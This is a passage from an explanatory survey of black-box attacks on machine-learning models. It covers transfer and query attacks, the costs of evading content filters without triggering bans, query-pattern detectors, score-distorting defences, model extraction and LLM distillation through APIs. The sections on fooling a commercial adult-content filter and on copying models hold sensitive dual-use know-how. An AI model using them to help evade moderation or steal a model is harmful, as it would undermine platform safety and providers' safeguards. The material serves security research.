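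Making the surrogate more accurate had mixed effects. Starting from a model already trained on a large collection of photographs made untargeted attacks about two points worse and targeted attacks about two points better. Adding layers didn't consistently help either. Of four VGG surrogates with 11 to 19 layers, the 16-layer one did best, by almost 8 points.

The services have had years to change since then, so the percentages are historical results. The gap between results in the laboratory and against services may have lasted longer, because an outsider still has to guess a service's architecture and training data.

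### Newer image classifiers

Architectures have become more varied, which makes a matching surrogate harder to find. MCGAttack learns from surrogate models what successful perturbations look like, then adapts to the target. Song and colleagues tested it on six undefended classifiers. With at most 100 queries per image, it fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images. Successful attacks took only four queries on average, so they must have relied mostly on what MCGAttack had learned beforehand. The success rate was between 20.9% and 49.4% on the other five models, which were a newer convolutional network, two transformers and two models built on a more recent design for processing sequences.

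One attack makes realistic edits to a picture, such as changing the weather or background, instead of small perturbations. A multimodal language model proposes the edits, and an image editor carries them out. The attack uses one classifier's scores to search for a picture that fools it. The resulting pictures transfer between architectures about as well as those of existing transfer attacks, which use the gradients of a surrogate model. The written edit instructions can also work on other pictures of the same class, and sometimes on another architecture. The classifiers seem to share a reliance on background and surface appearance, which attacks limited to small pixel changes would never reveal.

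### Starting on a surrogate and finishing with queries

An attacker who can query the target can combine transfer and query attacks. Suya and colleagues call these combinations hybrid attacks. In some, the surrogate provides a starting image or promising directions for a query attack. In others, the attacker uses the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, by retraining it or by changing the weight of each model in an ensemble.

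Suya and colleagues tested one published example, ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients to choose the directions in which it measures slopes. Its designers had shown that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison. Suya and colleagues therefore gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version first makes an adversarial example on the surrogates and sends it to the target, then runs Square Attack if that fails.

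| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. If the remaining images were about as hard as the average one, an average of 117 queries implies that roughly 95% of the images needed only the transfer attempt. That attempt takes one query per image, so an attacker with any plausible surrogate loses little by trying it first.

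### Defending against models anyone can download

A defender can guess which surrogates an attacker will use, because both have access to the same public models. The defender can make adversarial examples on those models and train the target to classify them correctly. Ensemble adversarial training does this with a fixed set of other models. Resisting these examples is less demanding than resisting every small change, so this training should reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures less than training against every small change would.

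Training a model on attacks made with surrogate models protects it against those surrogates and attacks, and against others only so far as they resemble them. An attacker may get around this defense by training a private surrogate, waiting for a new public model, or changing the attack method. Suya and colleagues found that the attack that performed best in most of their tests did worse than two others against a target trained this way. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points, so a defender who tests with a weak attack can greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

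Defences that mask the target's gradients don't protect against transfer attacks, because the attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, where the defence isn't running. Papernot, Jha and colleagues got past such defences with surrogates trained on the target's labels.

Queries weaken the protection further. Song and colleagues also tested CGAttack, which likewise learns from surrogates first, with the same limit of 100 queries. It fooled a model with ensemble adversarial training on 31.1% of images and an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 51.8%. It fooled each of the five newer, undefended classifiers on at most 22.2%. An unfamiliar architecture seems to have protected those models better than adversarial training protected the older ones, though perhaps only until attackers learn from surrogates of the same design.

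## What does a query cost, and can a defender ration queries?

Queries hold an attacker back only if they are expensive, slow or risky to send. A service can charge for each one, answer slowly, limit how many an account may send in a day, or ban accounts that send prohibited inputs. Fees and delays were a serious obstacle to early attacks. At one query a second and an invented price of $0.001 per query, the 1.2 million queries that Boundary Attack averaged per image would take two weeks and cost $1,200. DPAttack had an easier goal and averaged 180 queries, which would take three minutes and cost 18 cents, so the risk of a ban now matters more than the fee.

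### Why a blocked picture costs more than an allowed one

A filter exists to catch bad content, so a picture it blocks can get the sender into trouble, while a picture it allows usually goes unnoticed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore give the two kinds of query different prices:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

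Every query has a base cost $c_0$, which covers things like fees, bandwidth and rate limits. A query that the filter classifies as bad is flagged and also carries a penalty $c_{\text{flagged}}$, such as a suspended account. The penalty depends on the filter's decision, even when that decision is wrong, so it applies to a photograph of a puppy blocked by mistake but not to an adversarial example that gets through.

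They ran untargeted label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each picture's original class as the one the filter blocks. The table gives the median number of queries each attack took to bring the median change down to 10 in the $\ell_2$ norm or 8/255 (about 0.031) in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The last column gives the cost at invented prices of $0.001 per query plus $1 for each flagged query.

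| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $4,985 |
| $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $3,848 |
| $\ell_2$ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $1,531 |
| $\ell_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $955 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $1,793 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) | $244 |

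At these prices the base cost hardly matters, making up 33 cents of the $244 for RayS. RayS makes one eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump but costs about one seventh as much, because the filter flags a larger share of RayS's queries. Boundary Attack makes fewer than half as many queries as OPT but costs only 23% less.

The filter flags an even larger share of queries from attacks that use scores. Square Attack starts from the original picture and stops at the first wrong label, so the filter flags every query except the last. The total number of flagged queries can still be small, because the attack needs so few queries.

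### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

The attacker of the four-weight filter used ten queries to bisect the line between their starting picture and the original, and the filter blocked four of the ten pictures. Bisection keeps the total number of queries low but does not help the attacker avoid blocked pictures.

Debenedetti and colleagues liken the alternatives to the classic puzzle of finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. A broken egg stands for a flagged query, and a drop that the egg survives stands for a harmless one. If the building has 10,000 floors, halving the range each time takes about 14 drops and breaks about seven eggs. Someone with only one egg has to go up floor by floor, which can take up to 10,000 drops. With two eggs, about 200 drops are enough.

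How much an attack gains from this trade depends on how it uses its queries. RayS uses 64% of them to measure distances to the boundary, a task for which the trade works well. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, HopSkipJump uses 93% to test directions. About half of those tests land on the blocked side, and the attacker can't easily avoid this without already knowing where the boundary is.

A version of RayS that avoids flagged queries reduced them from 244 to 103 but raised harmless queries from 84 to roughly 290. At the invented prices, the cost falls from $244 to about $103. A compromise between the two versions made about 138 flagged queries and slightly fewer harmless ones than the original.

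For HopSkipJump under the $\ell_2$ norm, the same approach cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised harmless ones from about 800 to more than 1.1 million. The total cost would rise from \$955 to about \$1,750. The approach would save money only if the penalty for a flagged query were more than about 3,300 times the base cost of a query.

Debenedetti and colleagues used platform rules from 2023 to estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. Facebook barred an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but accepted albums of up to 1,000 photos. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The estimated range includes the break-even point for HopSkipJump, so it doesn't show whether the change is worthwhile.

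### A commercial image filter

They also tested both versions of RayS on a commercial filter for nudity and adult content, using 200 photographs. The filter rated each one from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts used, at seven flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS, avoiding flagged queries | 311 | 79 | 12 |

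These figures are for a median change of 32/255, or about 0.125, which is visible but leaves the picture recognisable. The filter was much harder to fool than the laboratory models. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because it accepts only pictures with whole-number pixel values, so the attack can't measure changes smaller than 1/255.

The accounts in the last column are hypothetical. This service sells a filter to other companies, so it expects such pictures and charges the same price for all of them. An attacker would face bans only on a platform that uses such a filter to check its users' uploads.

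### When harmless queries aren't free

An attack that minimises only flagged queries ignores how many harmless ones it sends. Salmani and colleagues show how this can hurt the attacker on a platform with a daily limit. Suppose an attack makes 100 flagged queries and a million harmless ones. If the platform suspends an account after ten flagged posts, the attacker loses 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, sending the harmless queries in one day takes more than 400 accounts. An attacker who is willing to wait could reuse the same accounts, so the daily limit mainly slows the attack.

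Their framework takes the cost ratio as an input and uses it to set how far to shift queries towards the harmless side. At a ratio of 1 it searches by ordinary bisection, and as the ratio grows it approaches the floor-by-floor search of the egg puzzle. It also shifts the queries that test directions, which the earlier work could not do.

The gain depends on the ratio between how much a flagged query and a harmless one count toward the budget. With a total budget of 10,000 and flagged queries counting twice as much as harmless ones, the framework reduced HopSkipJump's median $\ell_2$ change on one classifier from 2.24 to 2.13. With a budget of 250,000 and a ratio of 1,000, it reduced the change from 23.72 to 12.28. It also beat the attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues when only flagged queries counted.

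A defender could respond by making the penalty harsher, but that would also penalize honest users. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless picture in a hundred, someone who uploads an album of 1,000 harmless photos gets about ten flags. A rule that suspends accounts after seven flags would suspend that person as well as the attacker, unless someone checks the flags first.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

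A defender who records queries can look for attacks in progress, whether or not the filter flags the individual pictures. A query attack usually sends many nearly identical pictures, because the final adversarial example has to stay close to the original.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses fingerprints to detect the nearly identical pictures that an attacker sends. The system rounds each picture's pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into segments and computes a hash of each one, a short code that doesn't reveal the segment. A small selection of these hashes forms the fingerprint. Rounding removes most small differences, so nearly identical pictures share many hashes. If a new query's fingerprint overlaps enough with any stored one, the system treats the query as part of an attack and can refuse to answer.

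The defense compares each query with those from all accounts, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it. Li and colleagues tested the defense on five attacks. It detected most of them within two to six queries, and Boundary Attack, which starts from a very different picture, within 40 on average. It caught more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary Attack.

That last figure matters because an attacker keeps the answers received before a ban. An earlier detector caught fewer than 2% of the queries, so an attacker making 1,000 queries would have been detected fewer than 20 times and could have continued from new accounts. In Li and colleagues' tests, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded against that detector, but none succeeded when *Blacklight* refused to answer every query it detected.

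*Blacklight* also tests its detector against hypothetical attacks that learn the exact gradient from each query and so need very few queries. The detector caught all of the attacks modelled on Carlini-Wagner and 81% of those modelled on PGD. But later evaluations found that attackers who know how a detector works can often evade it if it relies only on similarity between queries, as *Blacklight* does.

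Harmless queries can also look alike. Li and colleagues say this is rare, which is plausible for a site where people upload holiday photographs, but less so for a service that analyses security-camera footage, where consecutive frames are often almost identical.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test to deal with this. The system first groups similar queries, then checks how the model's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack are related over time. Lee, Fang and Chang expect no such relation between the scores of harmless frames. The defender can run this test even if the service returns only labels, because the test uses the scores inside the system.

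On mixtures of harmless and attack queries, this detector had a detection rate of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for earlier detectors. A false-alarm rate of 0.06 could still be too high if attacks are rare. If one in a thousand groups of queries came from an attack and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every attack it caught. A service could use the detector to decide which accounts to examine, but would need more evidence before banning anyone.

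### Changing the scores

A different approach is to answer every query but make the scores less useful to an attacker. *Dashed Line Defense* changes the margin, the gap between the top two scores, and always keeps the label. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If $r$ is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, and $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1, the returned margin is the bottom of the interval plus one of two amounts:

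$$h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h\tau - h\,r$$

The returned margin rises with the true margin in the first case and falls as the true margin rises in the second. Narrow bands within each interval alternate between the two cases. With the paper's settings ($\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, for scores on the scale of logits), true margins of 5, 4.9 and 4 are returned as 0.3, 5.23 and 0.6. An attacker who goes from a picture with a true margin of 5 to one at 4.9 or 4 has made progress, but the returned margin is higher, so Square Attack would discard either new picture.

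*Dashed Line Defense* tested this on 1,000 photographs with Square Attack, a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. A WideResNet-50 kept 1.6% accuracy without the defence and 72.3% with it. The most successful of three attack variations that take the defence into account reduced accuracy to 60.9%. With an earlier defence of the same kind, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 22.2% in these tests, because that defence reversed the slope so regularly that the attacker could reverse the search.

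The variation that left the defended model with 60.9% accuracy is slow against any model, because it sometimes accepts pictures that look worse. It left even the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy. The defence therefore helped mainly by making the fast attack useless, and added less than three points against the slow one. A better variation, or a larger query budget, might reduce accuracy much further.

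*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that alters the returned probabilities rather than only the top score. It uses the model's gradients to find the direction in which an attacker would want to change the input, then chooses probabilities that make the slope the attacker measures point in a different direction. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but each query takes about 15% longer.

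When Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.05, the defence cut its success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ViT-B/16, the defence cut the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence cut it to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of images, compared with 36.2% and 40.5% for the best attacks on two other defences. This is weak evidence that the defence would survive an attack designed for it. One of the two attacks averages repeated answers to cancel out randomness, but this defence always gives the same answer to the same picture, so averaging only uses up queries. The other attack came from earlier work on a different defence.

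Both defences preserve accuracy but distort the scores. A margin of 5 between two logits corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, but the returned margin of 0.3 corresponds to only 57%. Someone who sends uncertain pictures to a human reviewer would send this one unnecessarily. Javeri and colleagues measured the distortion as the total change to all the probabilities, which can be at most 2. Their defence averaged 0.58, and the defences they compared it with averaged 0.11 to 0.33.

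### Attacks that never use the scores

An attacker who suspects that the scores are misleading can ignore them and use only the labels. Both defences leave every label unchanged, so a label-only attack works exactly as it would on the undefended model. *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledges that its defence makes no difference in this setting.

Judging by DPAttack and Square Attack, even a defence that altered the scores until they were completely useless would only double or triple the number of queries an untargeted attacker needs. A service that returned only the label would get the same protection without giving its users misleading numbers. Altering the scores makes sense only if users need some measure of confidence and can tolerate a distorted one.

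Transfer attacks don't use the target's scores either, and they leave no series of similar queries to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues count them as making no flagged queries at all, which is true of the search but not of an attempt that fails, because the filter then blocks the picture. (Training a surrogate on the target's labels takes flagged queries as well, since it needs examples of blocked content.)

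Under Facebook's 2023 rules, an attacker could have had six pictures blocked before the first one-day restriction. If each transfer attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the chance that the first seven would all fail would be less than 1%. Rationing queries therefore does little against an attacker who has a good surrogate and needs only one of several pictures to get through.

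## How close a copy can be trained on a model's answers?

A surrogate for a transfer attack only has to share some of the target's weaknesses. Someone who wants to stop paying for a service needs a copy that does the job about as well, and someone who wants to study a model's mistakes needs a copy that makes the same ones. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, therefore distinguish three aims of extraction. If $O(x)$ is the original's answer to an input $x$ and $C(x)$ is the copy's, they are:

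- Task accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the right answer $y$, or $\Pr[C(x)=y]$.
- Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, or $\Pr[C(x)=O(x)]$.
- Functional equivalence, which requires $C(x)=O(x)$ for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send.

Suppose the original is right on 95% of inputs and the copy on 94%. If the copy repeats all of the original's mistakes and makes one more per hundred inputs, the two agree on 99%. If they never go wrong on the same input, they disagree on 5% + 6% = 11% and agree on 89%. Either copy would serve a thief who wants a working classifier equally well. An attacker building adversarial examples on the copy would prefer the one with 99% fidelity, because more of those examples should work on the original.

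Fidelity also depends on which inputs the attacker tests. A copy can match the original on ordinary photographs and still differ from it on noise.

### The training loop

Attackers train a copy the same way they train a surrogate for a transfer attack. They query the target, train the copy on the target's answers, choose new inputs and repeat. They usually start from a public model that can already process images or text.

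The training step is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the target gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the copy gives it $q_k$, the copy's loss on that input is

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

For the picture (0.5, 0.6), the four-weight filter returns 0.574 for "block" and 0.426 for "allow", so the copy learns that this picture is close to the decision boundary. With label-only access, the attacker has to set $p_{\text{block}}$ to 1, and the copy learns only that the filter blocks the picture.

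### Copying a bird classifier without pictures of birds

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested whether an attacker needs pictures related to the target's task. They trained four image classifiers as targets and copied each one twice, once using its answers to its own training pictures and once using its answers to 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on each target's task.

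| Target's task | Target | Copy from the target's training pictures | Copy from 60,000 ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

ImageNet's categories include about 1% of the 200 bird species and none of the grades of eye disease, so the copies probably learned from the target's scores. The target still gives a photograph of a dog a score for each of the 200 species, and those scores carry information about the colours and textures that the target associates with each bird.

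An attacker needs far fewer queries if the pictures are related to the target's task. Querying the bird classifier with its own training pictures, only about 6,000 of them, produced a slightly better copy than querying it with ten times as many unrelated pictures. The targets and copies all started from networks trained on ImageNet, so they had a lot in common before the first query.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) counters that copies trained on public pictures are much less accurate when the pictures don't resemble the target's training data. The table partly supports this. The copy of the object classifier kept 96% of its target's accuracy, while the copy of the eye-disease classifier kept 82%.

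Choosing queries adaptively helped mainly when the attacker had suitable pictures to send. Orekondy and colleagues used a method that learns which categories of picture to send. It favours categories that draw confident and varied answers from the target, and on which the copy disagrees with the target. When the attacker's 2.2 million pictures included the target's training set, this method copied the bird classifier as well with 10,000 queries as random choice did with 60,000. With ImageNet pictures alone, it did 1.7 percentage points better than random choice on birds and 3.1 points worse on eye disease.

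An attacker can also train the copy on pictures they never send to the target. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, which guesses labels for the unsent pictures, to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.8% accurate. With 250 queries, MixMatch raised the copy's accuracy from 53.4% to 88.0%. With 4,000 queries, the copy reached 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% fidelity. The attacker in this test had all 50,000 of the target's training pictures, without their labels, which is a lot to assume.

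### Copying a text model with nonsense

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked versions of BERT, a public language model, that they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. They sent these models either random sequences of words or text from Wikipedia, and trained another BERT on the answers. For tasks that need a question, they made one up from words in the passage, so even the Wikipedia queries were partly nonsense.

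| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | \$62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | \$388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | \$115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | \$5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
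| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | \$516 | 76.1% | not tested | 72.7% |

The scores for finding an answer are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The copies that answer yes-or-no questions are worse than they look, because always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time.

Fidelity was only a little higher than accuracy. The Wikipedia copies agreed with their targets on 94.9% of the sentences in the first task and 82.2% of the pairs in the second.

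These copies depended heavily on BERT's general language training. Krishna and colleagues trained a small network without it, which scored 79.5 at finding answers when trained on real questions and the target's answers to them. With the Wikipedia queries, its score fell to 58.9, while a copy based on BERT scored only 4.5 points below the target, which had been trained on real questions and answers.

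### Inventing the pictures

An attacker with no suitable pictures can train a second network, a generator, to make them. The attacker trains the generator to produce pictures on which the copy and the target disagree, then trains the copy on the target's answers to them. Training the generator requires gradients through the target, which the attacker has to estimate from queries, as in a score-based evasion attack.

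Data-free methods need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Its standard budget was 2 million queries for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10. At the \$1 to \$2 per thousand queries that image services charged in 2018, 20 million queries would have cost \$20,000 to \$40,000, and 60,000 would have cost \$60 to \$120.

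Later methods use queries more efficiently. *CaBaGe* (2024) trains several generators, balances their images across classes and sends only some of them to the target. It reports higher accuracy than two earlier methods on all seven datasets when the query budget is small. It also works when the attacker doesn't know how many classes the target has.

### Scores help most when there are many classes

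Hiding the scores barely protected the BERT models. When Krishna and colleagues trained copies on labels alone, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of the three classification tasks. But for the classifier with 256 kinds of object, a copy trained on labels was only 76% to 84% as accurate as one trained on all the scores.

The number of classes probably explains much of this. With two classes the scores contain only one independent number, while with 256 they contain 255. The pictures also had little to do with the task, so a single label for one of them was close to meaningless.

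A service has to hide nearly all the scores to get this protection. A copy trained on only the top two scores reached 91% of the accuracy of a copy trained on all of them, and one trained on the top five reached 96%. With every score rounded to two decimals, the copy still reached 99%.

### How much the target's answers add

An attacker could train a decent model without the target, so a copy's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it learned from the target. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much the target's answers helped when copying a classifier that was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and got 84.2% of ImageNet right. Their best copy used about 130,000 ImageNet pictures as queries and reached 64.5%, almost 20 points below the target. The same method reached 62.5% with ImageNet's own labels for those pictures, so the target's answers added two points.

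They also trained copies on the full 1.3 million pictures, this time counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. The target scored 97.2%, the best copy 94.3%, and a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels 93.7%. An attacker who has pictures but no labels gains much more than this 0.6-point difference, because the target's answers serve as labels.

Copying a commercial service may save more, since the attacker has neither its data nor its labels. Orekondy and colleagues spent \$30 on queries to copy a service that describes faces, and their copy reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. They built their tests from the service's answers, which they screened by hand, so the figure partly measures fidelity to the service.

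### Why two copies of the same model disagree

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, and a graphics processor can return slightly different results for the same calculation. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of random choices in training by repeatedly training copies on one target's answers to pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. When those choices differed, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples raised agreement on ordinary test pictures only to 93.7%.

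They conclude that even an attacker who has the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) also cites this figure as the highest fidelity reached by an attacker with the training data and hyperparameters. But it applies to a task on which the models were about 90% accurate. More accurate models can disagree on fewer inputs, and on SVHN, where the target was 97.4% accurate, the same researchers trained a copy with 97.6% fidelity.

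Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern in text when they trained five question-answering models on the same data, varying only the random choices, and compared their answers. The average overlap was 96.9 on questions from the training set, 90.4 on new questions of the same kind, 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. A model's answer to nonsense therefore depends partly on the random choices made in training. Queries on which all five models agreed also produced better copies, presumably because those answers reflected the task more than chance.

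### Matching answers without matching weights

As with the four-weight filter, different weights can give identical answers. Suppose a unit in a ReLU network computes $\max(0,\,3x_1-2x_2)$ and the next layer multiplies the result by 4. Doubling the unit's weights and halving the multiplier gives

$$2\max(0,\,6x_1-4x_2) = 4\max(0,\,3x_1-2x_2)$$

The two networks give the same output on every input, so an attacker can't tell them apart by querying them. Swapping two units along with their connections also leaves every output unchanged. If the attacker sees only labels, even more networks fit the answers, because multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any label.

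Training produces differences beyond these because it rewards only matching answers. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recover the directions of some of a network's weights, then train the rest of the copy on the target's labels. On two small artificial targets, their copies agreed with the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. In another test, they worked out the signs of the recovered directions without using the target's weights. They got more signs wrong, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the target.

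On two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement reached only 56.4% and 58.3%, even though the researchers used information that a real attacker wouldn't have, including gradients. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 94.0% that Jagielski and colleagues reached, because that attack copied a different kind of network and the attacker had the training images. Still, knowing some of the weights doesn't guarantee a good copy. Computing the weights exactly requires different methods, which use queries to find where a network's slope changes.

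### Distilling a language model through its API

Fidelity is harder to define for a language model, because two correct answers may share no sentences. People who distil a language model mostly want task accuracy. They collect prompts, record the replies of the original model (the teacher) and fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the pairs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes replies with step-by-step reasoning as especially useful, because the student also learns how to break a problem down.

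The student learns to give replies similar to the teacher's on similar prompts. Its training data usually lacks the probabilities of the words the teacher didn't choose, since many providers now restrict access to them. The data may also lack the teacher's full reasoning. OpenAI, for example, shows users only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models. The student also doesn't learn how the teacher would respond to kinds of prompt that nobody sent. If those include prompts the teacher would refuse, the student may not learn to refuse them, and developers warn that unauthorised copies may lack the original's safeguards.

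Developers say that outsiders already do this on purpose. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had automated its access to OpenAI's models and routed queries through third parties to avoid detection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said the same month that attackers had used carefully designed prompts, some aimed at particular abilities and others covering a broad range of tasks. Libon and colleagues don't test these claims, which the companies make about their own competitors and customers.

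Resemblance between two models would be weak evidence for such a claim, because much of a copy's ability can come from its own earlier training. Records of accounts and queries would be better evidence, but the developers hold those records.

### Detecting copies and spoiling their training

A provider can try to detect queries from someone copying its model. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector to tell real inputs from their nonsense queries, and it was about 99% accurate on both the Wikipedia and random-word kinds. The service could then return random answers to suspicious queries. This defence doesn't work against an attacker with real inputs, and it gives bad answers to honest customers whose text is unusual.

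Watermarking is meant to identify a copy after it has been made. The provider deliberately gives wrong answers to a small random share of queries and records them. When 0.1% of answers were deliberately wrong, a copy of the sentence-comparison model repeated 52.8% of the planted errors, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on unaltered answers. But the provider must be able to query the suspected copy, so the method is useless if the attacker keeps it private. An attacker who expects a watermark can also try to remove it.

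Newer defences alter a language model's replies to make them bad training material. Libon and colleagues examined one of these, antidistillation sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives the next token $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the defence chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\ln p(y) + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\Big)$$

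where $\tau$ is the usual setting for randomness, $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence and $\Delta(y)$ estimates how much learning the token would harm a student. The provider doesn't have the attacker's student, so it uses a stand-in with weights $\phi$. If $g$ is the gradient of the stand-in's loss with respect to those weights, then

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\ln p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y)-\ln p_{\phi-\epsilon g}(y)}{2\epsilon}$$

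This is a central difference, like the one attackers use to measure slopes from scores. Suppose $\tau = 1$, the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, so the second token, which is more harmful, is now more likely.

In the defence's original evaluation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. That test assumed the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

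### More queries than prompts

Libon and colleagues set separate budgets for the number of queries $Q$ and the number of distinct prompts $D$, which the original evaluation had treated as a single budget. Good prompts can be hard to find, but repeating one takes only another query. They kept $D$ at 5,231 and varied $Q$, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student.

With $Q = D$, removing repeated nonsense from the replies already recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Asking again after a wrong answer added little, because each repeat took a query away from a new prompt. With $Q$ at least twice $D$, the attacker had enough queries for both repeats and new prompts. At the three weakest of the five settings tested, the student then did almost as well as it would have without the defence. When the service also let users write the beginning of the model's reply,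 accuracy rose by about another five percentage points. The same defence can therefore look strong or nearly useless depending on the query budget, which its evaluation never stated separately.

The extra queries are hard to forbid because paying users need them too. When a degraded model gives a wrong answer, the user has to ask again to get a correct one. If the model is right 70% of the time on every question, and each attempt is independent, the user needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ queries per question on average. If the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the rest, its overall accuracy is still 70%, but the average rises to about 1.56 queries.

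Libon and colleagues propose that tests allow the attacker as many queries as a legitimate user would need. They estimated how many queries such a user would need to get a correct answer and multiplied this by the number of prompts. At the stronger defence settings they considered, this query budget let the student model recover almost completely. Strengthening the defence increases the budget, because legitimate users have to retry more often.

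These results cover one defence, two small models and a set of problems with known answers. The defence might work better on open-ended tasks, where an attacker may be unable to tell which replies are wrong and so which prompts to repeat. Paying users would also have trouble spotting wrong answers on those tasks, and some would accept one that the undefended model wouldn't have given.

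## How can weights be computed exactly from a model's outputs?

An attacker can treat a model's answers as equations and solve for its weights. For a linear model, this takes few queries and no training. For a ReLU network, the attacker can solve for the weights one unit at a time. Training a copy on the answers, by contrast, produces a model that behaves similarly but has different weights.

### One equation per query

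Logistic regression is a linear model that returns a probability. With two classes and $d$ inputs, it computes $z = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the list of $d$ weights and $b$ is a constant, the bias. It then returns $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Someone who sees the exact probability can undo that last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can calculate the left-hand side, so each query gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. The answers to $d+1$ suitable queries determine them.

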